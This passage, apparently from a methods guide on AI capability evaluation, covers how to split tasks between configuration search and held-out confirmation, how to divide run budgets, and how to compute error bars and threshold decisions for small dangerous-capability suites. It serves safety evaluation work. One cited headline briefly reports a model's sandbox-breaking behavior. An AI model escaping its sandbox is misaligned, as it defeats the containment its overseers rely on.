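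They also checked for near-copies by scanning for shared phrases, and found no overlap between the March tasks and the search or validation tasks. No software project appears in both groups. They removed two March tasks because the official solutions failed the grader, a criterion that does not depend on how well any agent does.

The July set has 107 tasks, of which 87 are in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. It tests whether an improvement found on Python tasks carries over to other languages. It can't replace the March set, because if a harness loses its gain on the July tasks, the original gain could have been luck, or it could have been real but limited to Python. The July set is also slightly less separate from the search and validation sets, since three of its 20 Python tasks come from a project that appears in both.

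Even this design leaves some selection on test scores. Each search chose its harness by validation score, but the paper's summary compares the best VERSE result on the March tasks, 42.3%, with the best result of the existing search methods, 39.2%, and both were picked as best by their test scores. Averages over all four search methods avoid this problem. On their own, the methods averaged 33.9% on the March tasks, about the same as the starting harness, and with the full VERSE system they averaged 37.0%. On the July tasks, they averaged 27.9% on their own and 34.0% with VERSE. The advantage of VERSE therefore doesn't depend on picking the best case, though each combination rests on a single search.

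### A procedure for splitting and confirming

1. Group the tasks. Keep near-copies together, along with parts of one larger job and tasks that share a codebase, an author or a trick. If the claim is about new kinds of task, group by source.
2. Stratify the groups by difficulty, and by skill if the suite covers several. Use human working times or the starting configuration's pass rates, and keep transcripts of possible held-out tasks away from the search.
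3. Draw once, with a random number generator. An evaluator may set a limit on imbalance in advance and redraw if the split exceeds it. Redrawing after seeing the winner's held-out score would be another round of selection.
4. Record the draw before the search starts, including the task lists, the random seed and the reasons for the grouping. Also record the planned analysis: the baseline, the number of runs per task and the treatment of crashed runs. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering evaluations in advance.
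5. Lock access. Store the held-out tasks where neither the search program nor the proposer can open them, put someone who doesn't steer the search in charge of them, and log every access. Outsiders may want transcripts so that they can check the work. NIST notes that evaluators can share data on a representative subset of tasks and still preserve a held-out test set.
6. Freeze the configuration, including any memory that the search has built up. Freeze the model version and the grader too.
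7. Run once. Test the winner and the starting configuration on every held-out task, with the planned number of runs and in mixed order. If the evaluator changes the configuration after seeing the results, these tasks are no longer fresh for the new version.

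## Dividing a fixed budget between search and confirmation

Once the tasks are split, the evaluator has to divide a fixed budget of runs between search and confirmation. More search runs help find a better configuration, and more confirmation runs measure the chosen one more precisely.

### What the evaluator wants from the budget

The best division depends on the purpose of the result. If the evaluator wants to publish a lower bound on the model's success rate, a poor configuration and a wide error bar both reduce the bound, so search and confirmation each need a substantial share of the budget.

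Aiming for the narrowest interval makes sense only if the evaluator sets a minimum amount of search, such as 20 runs for each of 20 configurations, and uses the remaining runs for confirmation. Without that minimum, the best plan would be to skip the search and use every run on the starting configuration.

An evaluator judging whether a model reaches a danger threshold wants to minimize the chance of missing a capability the model has. A miss can happen because the search chose a poor configuration, or because a good one scored low by chance in confirmation. The best split of the budget between search and confirmation depends on how much evidence the evaluator requires. A loose rule requires only that the confirmation score reach the threshold, while a strict rule requires the whole confidence interval to lie above it.

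### A model for plentiful tasks

Suppose there are enough tasks for every confirmation run to use a new one (suites of a few dozen tasks are a separate problem). The search compares K configurations whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of s. It runs every configuration once on each task in the same set. Let v be the variance per search run from run noise and task-specific fit.

The winner's expected advantage over the average configuration is then

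gain = s × M(K) × s / √(s² + vK / search runs),

where M(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The product s × M(K) is what a perfect search would gain. The last factor is the correlation between search scores and true rates, which approaches 1 as the search gets more runs.

The confirmation score's 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.25 / confirmation runs).

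With a budget of 2,000 runs, 20 configurations, a spread of 5 points, and v = 0.15, as in the earlier illustrative example, an even split between search and confirmation gives each configuration 50 search runs. The noise in each configuration's search score then has a variance of 0.15/50 = 0.003. The gain is 0.05 × 1.87 × 0.05/√(0.0025 + 0.003), or 6.3 points, compared with 9.3 for a perfect search.

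| Share spent on search | Gain | Half-width | Gain minus half-width | Chance that the score reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 64% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 77% |
| 80% | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 81% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 79% |

*Gains and half-widths in percentage points; differences calculated before rounding. The threshold is 3 points above the average configuration's true rate.*

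The expected lower bound equals the average configuration's true rate plus the gain minus the interval's half-width. If that rate is 50%, an even split gives a lower bound of about 53%. The bound is highest when search gets about half the budget, and it stays within a quarter of a point of its maximum for any search share between 35% and 65%. Extreme splits lower it much more. For example, raising the search share from 80% to 90% improves the winner's true rate by 0.2 points but widens the interval by 2 points on each side.

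The last column uses the loose rule. At least one of the 20 configurations almost certainly exceeds this threshold, so a score below it is a miss. The chance of a miss is smallest when about 80% of the budget goes to search. Under the strict rule, the chance of clearing the threshold peaks at 52% with an even split and drops to 43% with 80% on search. At an even split, moving from the loose rule to the strict one adds 25 points to the chance of a miss, which is more than the difference between the best and worst splits in the table. However, the loose rule produces more false alarms when no configuration reaches the threshold, especially if the confirmation is small.

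### How the best share changes

The number of configurations affects both the best share and the result. With the other assumptions unchanged, the next table gives the share, to the nearest 5%, that produces the highest lower bound.

| Configurations | Best search share | Gain | Half-width | Gain minus half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 45% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
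| 20 | 50% | 6.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 55% | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With this budget, 15 to 20 configurations work best. A search through 100 includes better ones, but each gets only 11 runs, too few to identify them. *AdaEva* (2026), which studies searches for algorithms, describes the same trade-off between the number of candidates and the number of test cases for each. The best fixed number of test cases there depended on how consistently candidates ranked across them. Its method sets the number during the search, and it examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as a search that ran every candidate on every test case.

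The spread s matters most when it is small. At 2 points, the best search share falls to about 25%, because searching can gain little. At 10 points, it is still close to half. A smaller total budget also lowers the best share. With 500 runs, it is about 35%, and even at that share the expected lower bound is 2 points below the average configuration's true rate. With 10,000 runs, the best share is about half and the bound is 7 points above that rate.

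Evaluators rarely know s in advance, but they can estimate it from early search scores by subtracting the noise variance from the variance between configurations. If 20 configurations have had 20 runs each and their scores have a variance of 0.0100, noise accounts for 0.15/20 = 0.0075 of it, leaving 0.0025, a spread of 5 points. This estimate is very rough, with one standard error covering spreads from 0 to about 7.5 points. The evaluator may use such estimates to change the split, as long as the decision uses only search scores and confirmation has not begun.

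If a confirmation run costs four times as much as a search run, perhaps because an expert has to grade it, the best share of the budget to spend on search falls from about 50% to 40%. Running the starting configuration on every held-out task, as recommended earlier, doubles the cost of each confirmation task and lowers the best search share to about 45%. *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials* studies trials that first select a treatment and then confirm it, where the control group adds the same kind of expense because it takes up patients in both stages.

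Counting runs can also be misleading, because their costs differ. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) analysed records of 34 agent runs on 48 software bugs. An attempt at one of the hardest bugs cost $4.38 on average, against $2.59 for one of medium difficulty. In these data, estimates based only on medium tasks were typically 20% too low, so an evaluator who budgets for confirmation this way will run out of money. Recorded prices also need checking. One published cost was 11.7 times what the token counts implied, apparently because the logs had counted cached tokens twice.

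Under the loose rule, the best share of the budget to use for search rises from about 75% to 85% as the danger threshold rises from the average configuration's true rate to 6 points above it. Under the strict rule, the best share stays near half over the same range.

Beyond some point, more search may not improve the result. *Agent-UCT* (2026) compares three search budgets for methods that assemble workflows for AI agents. In each search, the five workflows that score best on the training data advance to a validation set, and the one that scores best there advances to a separate test. One workflow ranked fourth after 24 million units of token cost but sixth after 32 million, so it no longer reached validation. Larger budgets could change the shortlist and the winner without improving the winner's test score.

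### Dropping weak configurations early

The model gives every configuration the same number of search runs, so many runs are wasted on configurations that are clearly poor. Successive halving avoids some of this waste by testing all the candidates briefly, dropping the worse half, and testing the rest more.

With 1,000 search runs and 20 configurations, an evaluator might use four rounds:

1. All 20 configurations attempt 12 tasks.
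2. The best 10 attempt 25 more.
3. The best 5 attempt 50 more.
4. The best 2 attempt 125 more.

This takes 990 runs, and the last two configurations have 212 runs each instead of 50. The risk is in the first round, where the noise in a score after 12 tasks has a standard deviation of about 11 points, more than twice the spread between configurations. As a result, the search drops the truly best configuration about one time in five.

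Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving by replaying their records, revealing one result at a time and charging its cost. Running all 34 candidate agents on all 48 bugs cost $5,400. To reach their target, halving needed $354, or 6.5% of that, while testing every agent on randomly chosen bugs needed $756. The target was lenient, because it required only that the chosen agent's accuracy be statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable agent's in 80% of decisions, and with 48 bugs, 40% of all pairs of agents were indistinguishable. With a quarter of the full cost, halving picked the top-scoring affordable agent 60.5% of the time, and its choice scored 1.4 points lower than that agent on average.

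The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each run in advance. Without that knowledge, and with a stricter treatment of cases where a method recommended nothing, halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks. Stopping the whole search early worked less well. One rule, which ended the search when the predicted improvements became small, saved 16 percentage points of the budget on the software bugs but cut the share of acceptable choices from 76% to 61%.

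Halving methods scale well to large numbers of candidates. To keep a fair chance of picking the best one, their budget only has to grow in proportion to the number of candidates, while many well-known alternatives need faster growth (Li, Fan and Hong, 2023, *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*). Li and colleagues prove that a simpler, greedy method scales equally well when one candidate is clearly the best. It tries every candidate once, then always gives the next run to the one with the highest average so far. An unlucky first run can exclude the best candidate for good, so they recommend running each candidate several times before the greedy phase. They assume a fixed list of candidates, whereas an adaptive search keeps adding new ones.

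In an adaptive search, dropping candidates after very little testing also gives the proposer less reliable scores to learn from. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* tests a compromise for searches of 80 proposals. The first ten candidates run on all 300 search items and later ones on only 60. Successive halving then picks the winner from the whole pool.

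On four question-answering and instruction-following benchmarks, this method used about half as many runs as testing every candidate in full. Its winners averaged 70.8% on the test set in one search framework, against 69.7% with full testing, and 72.3% against 70.9% in the other. Each setting had only three searches, whose results often varied by more than these differences, so the method may not be better than full testing, but it shows no sign of being worse. Without the halving stage, the average fell by 1.7 points in the first framework. Searches that gave the proposer no scores did worse even with halving at the end, averaging 67.8% and 64.0% in the two frameworks.

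The paper's halving stage chooses a winner using the search items, so its runs count as search in the budget model, even though the paper calls the stage "final confirmation". The confirmation score comes from a separate test set that neither stage uses.

### Scoring candidates on selected tasks

A task that every candidate passes or every candidate fails doesn't help the evaluator choose between them. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) therefore favors tasks on which earlier candidates had mixed results. It draws tasks at random, and if a share p of past attempts at a task succeeded, the task's weight is mainly p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Tasks with few past attempts get extra weight, and tasks that no candidate has solved keep a small chance of selection in case a better candidate can solve them.

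The selected tasks are not a fair sample, so the method corrects the scores. The simplest correction gives a task with a one-in-five chance of selection five times the weight of a task that was certain to be selected. This makes scores comparable between candidates tested on different tasks.

On three text-classification datasets, Miyai and colleagues ran searches with a fifth of the usual evaluations. The winning harnesses averaged 49.3% on held-out questions, against 48.6% for a full search. The estimated scores were only moderately accurate. In one search, their rank correlation with the scores on all 130 validation questions was 0.62. The chosen harness ranked 12th of 60 on the full set, scoring 51.3% against 54.7% for the top one. With 7% of the evaluations, the correlation was 0.13.

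Selecting tasks can save a smaller share of tokens than of runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, the selected tasks used 3.2 million input tokens per run with one model, while randomly drawn tasks used 0.7 million. An evaluator could have done more than four times as many random runs with the same number of tokens. Miyai and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of runs. The harness found with selected tasks solved 62% of the tasks, and the one found with random tasks solved 60%. Neither figure is a confirmation score, because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final scoring.

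Their method also fixes the number of tasks per candidate in advance, so it can't drop a clearly weak candidate early or test two close rivals further. The scaffold-evolution study combines selected tasks with halving. It also shows why candidates should face the same tasks. Among pairs whose scores on the full search set differed by at most 3 points, the search ranked 73% correctly when all candidates shared one set of informative items and 67% when each candidate had its own set.

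The evaluator should draw the confirmation tasks at random, because a set of tasks on which candidates differ unusually widely gives the wrong average. Correcting for the selection can produce a badly wrong estimate when a few tasks carry most of the weight. In one trial by Miyai and colleagues, a candidate solved one of three sampled tasks, and the correction raised its estimated score from 33% to 86%. They switched to another formula for that benchmark, but a random draw avoids the problem.

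### Sending several finalists to confirmation

When the top three scores are nearly equal, an evaluator may want to run all three configurations on the held-out tasks rather than rely on one. However, the best of the three held-out scores is inflated again, by about 1.8 points on average if the configurations are equally good and share 1,000 confirmation runs on the same tasks.

The evaluator can correct for this by widening all three intervals so that they hold together with 95% probability. A simple correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.39. Each finalist also gets only a third of the runs, so the half-width grows from 3.1 to 6.6 points. In the main example, this loss of precision is larger than the benefit, since the winner's expected true rate would rise by only about 2 points even if the confirmation always identified the truly best finalist.

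*Data-driven Design of Randomized Control Trials with Guaranteed Treatment Effects* (Cortes-Gomez, Raman and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice for medical and social programmes. Its trials screen all the treatments, test some of them again in a second stage, and report the highest lower bound on a treatment's effect from that stage. In simulations with ten treatments, the best of these designs used 30% of the budget for screening. Its bound was 7% higher than the bound from a trial that tested every treatment equally throughout. When screening used 70% of the budget, the advantage was 1%.

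Their treatments had success rates from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so a short screening was enough to find a good one. With that spread, ten configurations and 2,000 runs, the budget model also gives a best search share of about 30%. Configurations of a single AI model usually differ far less, so they need a longer search.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues compared their method, which can keep several finalists, with keeping only one. With 1,000 total observations, keeping one gave a lower bound that was 13% smaller, but with 40,000 it was 3% larger. Part of the advantage of keeping several may be an artefact, because their formula guarantees each finalist's lower bound separately and they then report the highest. Correcting for three finalists would widen the margin of error by about 17% at their 90% confidence level.

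An evaluator with several finalists can avoid this correction by naming one as the main result before the confirmation and reporting the others as secondary. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose among the finalists on a validation set, as in *Agent-UCT*, and count those runs against the search budget.

### Stopping the confirmation early

If a configuration is far above or below a danger threshold, a few hundred confirmation runs may be enough to show which side it is on. The evaluator can then save the remaining runs, but only if the stopping rule was set before the first run. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stopping once it excludes the threshold raises the error rate above 5%. When the true rate is exactly at the threshold, the interval wrongly excludes it about 8% of the time with two equally spaced checks and about 14% with five.

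A standard rule from clinical trials makes the first check much stricter than the last. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the evaluator plans 1,000 runs with one check halfway. The confirmation stops after 500 runs only if the score is at least 6.3 points from the threshold. Otherwise, the final score has to differ from the threshold by just over 3.1 points, nearly the same margin as without the early check. The confirmation would stop halfway about 96% of the time for a configuration with a true rate of 60%, but only about 3% of the time for one with a true rate of 52%.

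Stopping early also biases the score. With a true rate of 55%, the confirmation would stop halfway about 29% of the time, and those scores would be 2.6 points too high on average, because it stops only when the first half scores high. Averaged over all confirmations, the bias is 0.4 points. An evaluator who needs an accurate rate as well as a yes-or-no answer should complete the planned runs or use an estimate that accounts for the stopping rule.

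The tasks must run in random order, and the check must wait until every run in the first half has finished. Failed attempts at hard tasks can take longer than successes, so the first results to come in may look better than the whole set.

Early stopping during confirmation also affects how large the search should be. *Planning multi-arm screening studies within the context of a drug development program* finds that when confirmatory trials can stop early, the best screening stage is smaller and tests slightly fewer treatments. A poor treatment that passes screening then uses less of the budget, because the confirmatory trial can drop it quickly. An AI evaluator gets the same saving only if there are enough fresh held-out tasks to test a second configuration after the first fails, and if the plan's error rates account for that second test.

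### What statisticians have found about split fractions

Statisticians have studied how to divide data between choosing a question and answering it. Neufeld and colleagues point out that one advantage of splitting is control over how much information goes to each purpose. No single fraction works best everywhere, but in many studies, moderate deviations from the best fraction for a given problem do little harm.

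An even split is a common recommendation. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) cites simulations in which it was a good compromise for choosing the relevant variables in a regression and then estimating their effects. Other problems favour keeping more of the data for the second step. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) use a planning sample to choose which of many health outcomes to test and an analysis sample to test them. They recommend using about 60% of the data for analysis if the aim is to avoid even one false finding, and about 90% if a small proportion of false findings is acceptable. (One passage assigns these percentages to the planning sample, but the paper's method and results show that they belong to the analysis sample.) Under the stricter aim, in the simplest case with 200 matched pairs of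 people and 1,000 outcomes, any analysis share from 58% to 76% gave at least 95% of the best achievable power.

These fractions don't carry over directly to capability searches. Each person in Yin and Small's data provides information on every outcome, so screening 1,000 outcomes takes no more people than screening one. In a capability search, every configuration needs its own runs. If one search run could score all 20 configurations at once, the best share of the budget to spend on search, according to the budget model, would fall from about half to a quarter.

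The best fraction can also depend on the complexity of the statistical model. *On the choice of the splitting ratio* (2022) shows that one general-purpose data-splitting test loses power rapidly as the number of parameters grows if it uses a previously proposed ratio, but keeps its power if the ratio is tuned to the problem.

Choosing too early can make errors more likely. In simulations for *Treatment selection in multi-arm multi-stage designs*, which concerns a trial on bleeding after childbirth, selecting the best treatment after 17% of the planned information instead of 11% raised the chance of choosing correctly from 82% to 88% and the chance of detecting a real benefit from 73% to 78%. Similarly, in the budget model, extra search helps most when the search is very short.

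In *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier that gives a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one 80% of the time. They used one part of the data to choose among 16 versions of the method and another to set the cutoff for including a label. As the share used for choosing rose from 20% to 80%, the average size of the label sets barely changed, but the size of the largest sets varied twice as much between repeated splits. They recommend increasing the share used for choosing until the choice stabilises, then using the rest to set the cutoff. In their data, the choice stabilised when that share was about a third.

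An evaluator can apply this rule by resampling the search tasks and counting how often the same configuration wins. But a stable choice isn't always attainable or necessary. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the most frequent winner never won more than 52% of the time, however much data went into the choice. When several configurations are almost equally good, the winner will keep changing, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The evaluator should stop searching when more runs would barely raise the winner's expected true rate, even if the winner is still uncertain.

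## What goes wrong when the suite has a few dozen tasks

The budget calculations assumed that every confirmation run could use a new task. Many dangerous-capability suites have between 10 and 50 tasks, so holding out half leaves very few for either search or confirmation.

### Small suites in current use

Two recent reports show how small these suites are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, covers an OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

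| Suite | Model | Tasks | Runs per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | Mythos 5.1 | 10 | Several | 1 pathogen met all criteria |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | Several | 59% on average, 9 solved at least once |
| Atomic Challenges (narrow hacking tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | 22 | Several | 20 solved at least once |
| ExploitBench (bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | Mythos 5.1 | 41 | 10 | Full exploit in 54% of runs |
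| Firefox 147 (turning crashes into exploits) | Mythos 5.1 | 50 | 5 | Full exploit in 98% of runs |

*Results from Anthropic and Irregular. The ExploitBench runs are five in each of two modes.*

Anthropic also reports a virology test with two long tasks. Exercises with human participants are small too. In one quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Even if their answers were independent, a 95% interval for that share would run from 57% to 93%.

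Other suites are far larger. ExploitGym, which Anthropic also used, has 869 software vulnerabilities, and Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. If those vulnerabilities were independent, the margin of error would be only 1.4 points. Suites like these can be large because they can draw on public records of known bugs. When experts have to write or label every item, the cost keeps a suite small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

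Several small suites are also so close to their ceiling that they barely distinguish between good configurations. If two configurations have true pass rates of 95% and 99% and their results are independent, both will pass all of 20 tasks about 29% of the time. Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that nearly saturated benchmarks had contributed to confusion about whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The released version was much better at developing exploits. The Decoder reported that both models also saturated AISI's cyber tests, which left wide uncertainty in the estimates of their abilities.

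### What 20 held-out tasks can measure

Suppose an evaluator splits 40 tasks into 20 for search and 20 for confirmation. With one run per task, each confirmation task counts for 5 percentage points. If the selected configuration passes 10 of the 20, the 95% Wilson interval (explained below) runs from about 30% to 70%. If it passed 20 of 40, the interval would run from about 35% to 65%.

More runs per task help less than one might expect. With n tasks and m runs on each, the half-width of a 95% interval for the general rate is approximately

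1.96 × √((difficulty variance + fit variance + run variance/m) / n).

The next table uses the variances from the earlier illustrative example: 0.10 for difficulty, 0.03 for fit and 0.12 for run noise.

| Runs per task | General rate, 20 tasks | General rate, 40 tasks | Rate on the same 20 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 15.5 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
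| 10 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 15.8 | 11.2 | 0 |

*Half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points.*

With 20 tasks, the half-width of the interval for the general rate never falls below about 16 points, however many times the evaluator runs them. One run on each of 40 tasks gives a slightly narrower interval than unlimited runs on 20. To get within 10 points of the general rate, the evaluator needs 96 tasks with one run each or 55 with ten runs each. With fewer than 50 tasks, the evaluator can't reach that precision with any number of runs.

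If the claim concerns only these 20 tasks, ten runs per task reduce the margin of error to about 5 points. An evaluator could therefore use the same 200 runs to report a pass rate of 50% with a margin of 5 points or 16.5 points, depending on whether the claim extends beyond these tasks. An evaluator who reports the narrower margin has to state that it applies only to the tasks tested.

Repeated runs are more useful for measuring the winner's gain over the starting configuration than for measuring its own pass rate, because both configurations face the same tasks and the shared difficulty cancels out. On 20 tasks, ten runs of each configuration reduce the half-width of the interval around the gain from 24 points to 12.7. That may be enough to confirm a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the winner's own pass rate is above a danger threshold.

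### Error bars for small suites

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Twenty results are often too few for this approximation, particularly when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual 95% interval on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew each model's true pass rate at random between 0% and 100%, generated results, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, less often.

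The problem is clearest when a configuration passes all 20 tasks. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 tasks can't establish the true pass rate exactly. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, gives the same 100% to 100% interval because resampling 20 passes can only produce passes.

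The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed score. It keeps every true rate θ for which the score is within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. For an observed pass rate p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Passes out of 20 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
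| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The two intervals are similar for pass rates in the middle of the range but differ near the ends, where many current suites fall. With 20 tasks and a true pass rate of 95%, the usual interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, because 36% of tests end in a perfect score. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, slightly less than the intended 95%, because it is accurate on average across true rates but not at every one.

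Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all pass rates are equally likely and then updates on the results. After S passes in N tasks, the evaluator takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, which standard statistical software provides. For 20 passes in 20 tasks, the interval is 84% to 99.9%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

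All of these intervals assume one independent result per task, so repeated runs can't count as extra tasks here either. If 20 tasks are each run ten times and 100 of the 200 runs pass, entering those totals into the Wilson formula would give a half-width of 6.9 points instead of 16.5.

Bowyer and colleagues studied an equivalent problem, in which several questions about the same text form a cluster. Neither the usual confidence interval nor a standard correction for clusters worked on small sets. The only method that worked at every size they tried was a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own pass rate and estimates how much those rates vary. The evaluator can apply this model to repeated runs by treating each task as a cluster. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, one that accounts for the pairing.

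"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" warns against the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), but deliberately gives no exact cutoff. The better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large sets, so an evaluator can use them for suites of any size. Whichever method is used, the evaluator has to calculate the error bars from the confirmation runs, not the search.

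### When every task fails

An evaluator who sees no successes may want to conclude that the model lacks the capability. If a configuration's true pass rate is p, it fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest pass rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This upper bound is 13.9% for 20 tasks and 7.2% for 40, so splitting a 40-task suite in half almost doubles the highest pass rate the evaluator can't rule out. A configuration with a true pass rate of 13.9% that tried once at each of ten new, independent targets would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound falls to 5% if all 59 tasks in a suite fail, and to 1% if all 299 do.

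Running each task ten times lowers the upper bound on the success rate only for the tasks in the suite. If all 200 runs on 20 tasks fail, the configuration's average success rate on those tasks is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But suppose the configuration always solves 13.9% of tasks of this kind and never solves the rest. A random sample of 20 would contain no solvable tasks 5% of the time, and repeating the runs would not change that. Without an assumption about how success varies between tasks, the upper bound on the success rate across all tasks of this kind stays at 13.9%.

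The bound also applies only to the tested configuration. A report of no successes should therefore give the configuration, the number of tasks and the bound, and should not describe the bound as a limit on what the model can do.

### Missing skills and a weaker search

A 40-task suite may contain only a few tasks that bear directly on a danger threshold. If there are three, a random split into halves puts all of them on the same side 23% of the time. Half of those splits leave no relevant task for the confirmation, and the rest leave none for the search, in which case the configuration may be badly set up for the skill that matters most.

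A stratified split can prevent this, but it can't add evidence. With three relevant tasks, one side gets two and the other gets one. A winning configuration might then pass 12 of 20 confirmation tasks but fail the only one relevant to the threshold. The 60% average would be weak evidence about whether the model has the dangerous skill.

Scores for individual domains have the same weakness. Irregular's 22 Atomic Challenges cover three domains, or about seven per domain if they are evenly divided. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect success rate in two domains and 52% in the third, which tests evasion. The 95% Wilson interval for seven passes in seven tasks goes down to 65%, so a perfect score in one domain is not strong evidence that the true success rate is close to 100%.

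The search also becomes less reliable with half as many tasks. With 20 configurations, a spread of 5 points in their true rates and one run per task, the winner's expected advantage over the average configuration falls from 5.9 to 4.7 points. The expected inflation in its search score rises from 8.9 to 14 points.

The search can make up for having fewer tasks by running each one more times. Five runs on each of 20 tasks raise the winner's expected advantage to 6.5 points, which is higher than with one run on each of 40 tasks. Confirmation can't make up for fewer tasks this way, because run noise is only a small part of its uncertainty once each task has several runs. An even split therefore gives the search too many tasks when tasks are scarce and extra runs are easy to add.

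| Split of 40 tasks | Winner's expected advantage | Half-width of the confirmation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 search, 20 confirmation | 6.9 | 16.5 | −9.6 |
| 10 search, 30 confirmation | 5.7 | 13.5 | −7.8 |

*Percentage points, with ten runs per task in both stages and 20 configurations.*

The last column is the expected lower bound minus the average configuration's true rate. It is negative in both cases, so the evaluator would usually publish a bound below the true rate of an average, untuned configuration. The second split gives a bound almost 2 points higher. This calculation assumes that the evaluator wrote the 20 configurations in advance. A proposer that learns from failures would have only ten tasks to learn from, and would be more likely to produce changes that work only on those tasks.

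### False reassurance and false alarm

A wide interval is a particular problem when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a developer treats a capability as dangerous if the model passes at least 50% of tasks of a certain kind. The evaluator has 20 randomly drawn tasks, runs each once, and has to choose how many passes are enough to flag the model.

| The evaluator flags the model if it passes | Missed when the true rate is 60% | Flagged when the true rate is 40% |
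|---|---|---|
| At least 15 of 20 | 87% | 0.2% |
| At least 10 of 20 | 13% | 24% |
| At least 6 of 20 | 0.2% | 87% |
| At least 20 of 40 | 7% | 13% |

The 15-pass rule is the strict rule from the budget section, which requires the whole confidence interval to be above 50%. With so few tasks, it misses most models whose true pass rate is moderately above 50%. A model needs a true pass rate of 80% to be flagged 80% of the time, so requiring statistical proof in effect raises the threshold from 50% to about 80%.

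The rule of six passes flags the model unless the whole interval is below 50%. It almost never misses a model with a true rate of 60%, but it also flags most models with a true rate of 40%. With 20 tasks, no rule makes both errors rare. An evaluator who simply compares the score with 50% needs about 65 tasks to bring both error rates in this example down to 5%.

The right rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm can delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, while a miss can give attackers access to a dangerous model. When a miss would do much more harm, the evaluator should flag the model unless the evidence shows that it is below the threshold. An evaluator can also report "undecided" and ask for more testing while precautions stay in place. On 20 tasks, though, any result from 6 to 14 passes would be undecided, and a model with a true pass rate of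 60% would score in that range 87% of the time.

Some developers try to leave a safety margin by testing for a weaker capability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody knows whether the gap between the two is large enough to give a warning. Measurement error reduces whatever warning the gap provides. If the strict rule doesn't reliably flag the weaker capability until the pass rate is 80%, the dangerous capability may already be present by then.

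Real thresholds can rest on even less evidence. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. The first score would not have counted as notable if it had been 0.01 lower. The lower of the DNA-screening test's two concern levels requires success on all ten pathogens with at least one method. A model with a 90% chance of success on each pathogen, given one independent attempt at each, would meet a ten-out-of-ten rule only 35% of the time.

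Anthropic combined both tests with expert testing instead of letting either test decide the outcome alone. It concluded that the model might have the lower-tier weapons capability and applied the corresponding safeguards. This is close to the cautious rule and reduces the risk of missing a capability when a small suite gives an unclear result.

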